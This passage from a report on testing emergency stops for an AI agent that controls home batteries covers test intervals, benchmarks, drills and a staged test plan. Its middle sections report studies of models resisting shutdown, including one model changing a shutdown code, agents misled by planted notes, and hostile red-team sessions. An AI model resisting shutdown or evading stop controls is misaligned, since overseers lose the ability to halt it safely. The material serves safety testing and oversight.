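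The formula divides by 2 because a fault starts, on average, halfway between two tests. At 0.02 failures a year, the mechanism is unavailable 1% of the time with yearly tests and 0.08% with monthly ones. If the company needs one emergency stop a year, a stop would fail about once in 100 years with yearly tests and once in 1,200 years with monthly ones.

The company would struggle to confirm the rate of 0.02 failures a year. By the same rule as before, showing that the rate is below this would take about 150 years of service without a failure. A manufacturer could pool the records of many customers, as long as they use the same mechanism in a similar way.

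The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. *Safety*, an article on the industry site Automation.com, warns that engineers often overlook test coverage, the fraction of dangerous failures a test can reveal. Suppose the monthly test checks that each controller acknowledges a stop command but not that the inverter's power falls. It finds 90% of failures, and the other 10% stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after ten years. The unavailability is then

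0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

That is slightly worse than a complete test once a year. The company would gain more from reading the district meter during the monthly test than from testing every week.

Repairs add to the time without protection. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a safety valve in an undersea oil well takes a month to repair. It is under repair about 0.6% of the time and has a hidden fault for roughly another 1.8%. The repair time does no harm if the equipment is in a safe state meanwhile. The battery company can ensure this by keeping the agent switched off in any district whose stop mechanism is out of order.

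### What existing tests cover

Researchers published many tests of AI agents for physical equipment in 2025 and 2026. Most measure whether the agent does its job well or whether it proposes something unsafe.

Tests in working buildings mainly measure energy use and comfort. For example, *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that energy use fell in the Office-in-the-Loop programme and that dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3%. *Buildrix* (2026) surveys benchmarks for agents in building engineering and finds that most test single tasks, such as answering technical questions or editing a building's digital model.

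*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out an engineer's study of a power grid. In the pilot version, the agent searches a small model grid for pairs of failures that would overload a power line. A hidden program then recalculates the physics, so the agent can't score well with a convincing but wrong report. De Curtò and de Zarzà varied deadlines and forecast errors on their simulated line but did not test stopping the agent.

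*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests the actions an agent proposes for a simulated chemical reactor or distillation column. An agent can identify a fault correctly and still recommend an action that it has no authority to take or that relies on a suspect reading. Each proposal must pass five checks, which cover its record, its evidence, the agent's understanding of the hazard, the agent's authority and the physical consequences. A proposal that fails any check gets no overall score, so a large saving cannot make up for a safety failure. Holding, asking for verification and calling a person are all valid actions, and in one case calling a person is the only right answer. Misra and colleagues stress that a pass does not certify a system as safe.

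Security researchers also test agents. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put teams of language models in charge of a simulated nuclear control room. The plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of hostile sessions, depending on the model. *PLCBench* (2026) uses real industrial controllers and checks for independent evidence of a physical effect, because a controller can accept a command that changes nothing in the process.

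The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announces Stormbreaker, a testbed for agents in power systems and operational technology. Its users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The second method would work well for testing a stop mechanism. The battery company could raise the share of lost messages until coverage fell below its target, and so learn how much margin it has on an ordinary day.

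None of these tests measures how long a stop takes or how many devices it reaches. One experiment does test stopping an agent that controls physical equipment. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steered a robot dog around a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the model resists less on the real robot, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

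The robot test checks whether one agent will accept a stop command. Australia's solar drills check whether a stop command reaches a large fleet of panels, but no agent controls those panels. A company that puts an agent in control of thousands of devices needs to know both, and no published test checks them together.

### Whether live drills are too dangerous

A drill can cause the disturbance that the stop is supposed to prevent. The company can limit the danger by starting with one district, on a mild afternoon, with the batteries at low power. The network company should know in advance, even if the duty operator does not.

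A company can use the rule in Xia's gate to choose the size of a drill's first step. The gate tries half of a requested change if the voltage would stay within a safety margin even at 1.5 times the predicted effect, and otherwise tries a quarter. Suppose a drill is predicted to add 2 MW to a power line. If the line has 4 MW to spare, the company can go ahead, because even 1.5 times the prediction, 3 MW, would fit. If it has only 2.5 MW to spare, the company should stop half the batteries first, compare the meter with the prediction, and continue only if they agree.

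Regular drills also create the risk that staff will mistake a real emergency for a drill. Staff at the Polish heating plant assumed that a contractor had stopped the turbine, and drills would give the battery company's operators another innocent explanation for a real emergency. Operators should treat every alarm as real until the safety engineer confirms otherwise, and the engineer must be able to call off a drill within seconds.

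Some equipment is too dangerous for a full live test. For example, a company should not cut the cooling of a working reactor to see whether the backup starts. It can instead test the backup pump while the main one is running, and test the complete sequence using simulation and hardware in the loop. For the batteries, live drills are worth the risk, because without them the company will first test its stop command in an emergency, on all 20,000 batteries at once.

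### Whether an agent behaves differently in a test

An agent that behaves well in a test can behave differently in service, and small changes to the test can alter the result. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models in software. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when the instructions told them not to. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put standing rules.

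Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a brief investigation of one of Palisade's test environments. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model resisted shutdown because it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when they told it that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task. This explanation is less alarming than a wish to survive, but a battery agent that keeps trading to finish its task is just as hard to stop. The finding suggests that companies should test agents with the exact instructions they will use in service, and test again whenever they change those instructions.

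To test the external controls, the company can replace the agent with a simple program that never cooperates, keeps sending setpoints after the stop and uses every credential the agent has. If the batteries still stop, the result does not depend on how the real agent behaves under observation. A capable agent could find gaps that this program would miss, so people should also try to get around the controls in the simulator.

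Xia's experiments with Claude models as agents support testing the controls separately. When the agents had access to independent meter readings, they often checked them without being told to. But a misleading note or a wrong phase label led them to approve unsafe requests. The gate then blocked nearly all of these. When Xia offered the gate to the agents as a tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce the violations. The remaining violations were requests that the gate wrongly approved, so better behaviour by the agents would not have prevented them.

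### A test plan for the battery fleet

The plan below uses the numbers from the battery illustration. Another fleet would need its own, starting from the time until harm.

| Stage | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,000 stops with random faults, times and weather | No online battery follows the agent after the deadline, and no power line exceeds its limit |
| Real controllers on a simulated grid | Each of the 6 faults and 15 pairs, 15 times, on every controller model and software version (315 runs each) | No controller obeys an expired lease or an old permission number |
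| One live district | 20 stops of 500 batteries at 1 kW each, with the uncooperative program in place of the agent | At most 20 batteries miss the command after 30 seconds, the rest stop within 15 minutes, and the district meter shows at least 90% of the expected change |
| Unannounced drills | 30 drills, one a week, spread over all shifts | Detection within 3 minutes, a stop order within 7 minutes of the fault, and a confirmed manual mode within 20 minutes |
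| Whole fleet | One stop a year at 1 kW per battery, spread over ten minutes | At most 500 batteries miss the command, and power changes by no more than 2.2 MW in any minute |
| False stops | 90 days of live operation | No needless fleet-wide stop |

Some of these pass marks look lenient because they allow for chance variation. On average, 10 of the 500 batteries in a district are offline, but the number varies. A pass mark of 98% coverage would fail the district on nearly half of the days when nothing is wrong, whereas more than 20 batteries would be missing by chance in only about one test in 600. When offline batteries reconnect, they send records that the company can use to check whether they stopped on time.

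The other pass marks provide only limited evidence. Thirty successful drills show that operators fail less than about 10% of the time, which is only the ordinary performance HSE assumes. Ninety days without a needless fleet-wide stop show that such stops happen less than once a month. The company would need three years without one to show that they happen less than once a year.

Once the agent is in service, the company should run a test stop in two districts every working day. This tests the central stop server daily and covers all 40 districts about once a month, the interval used to calculate the 0.08% figure. It adds about 12 short stops a year for each battery, compared with more than 200 from lapsed leases. Staff should choose the test times at random, including cold evenings when the grid can handle the change, because a manager whose income depends on the agent may prefer to test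 on quiet afternoons.

As in ADMITBench, a good result in one row should not make up for a failure in another. If a district fails, the agent loses control of it until somebody has found the cause and the district has passed again. If the cause is in software that all the batteries share, the agent loses control of the whole fleet. A new software version starts again at the simulation stage, because trials of the old version provide little evidence about faults the update introduced.
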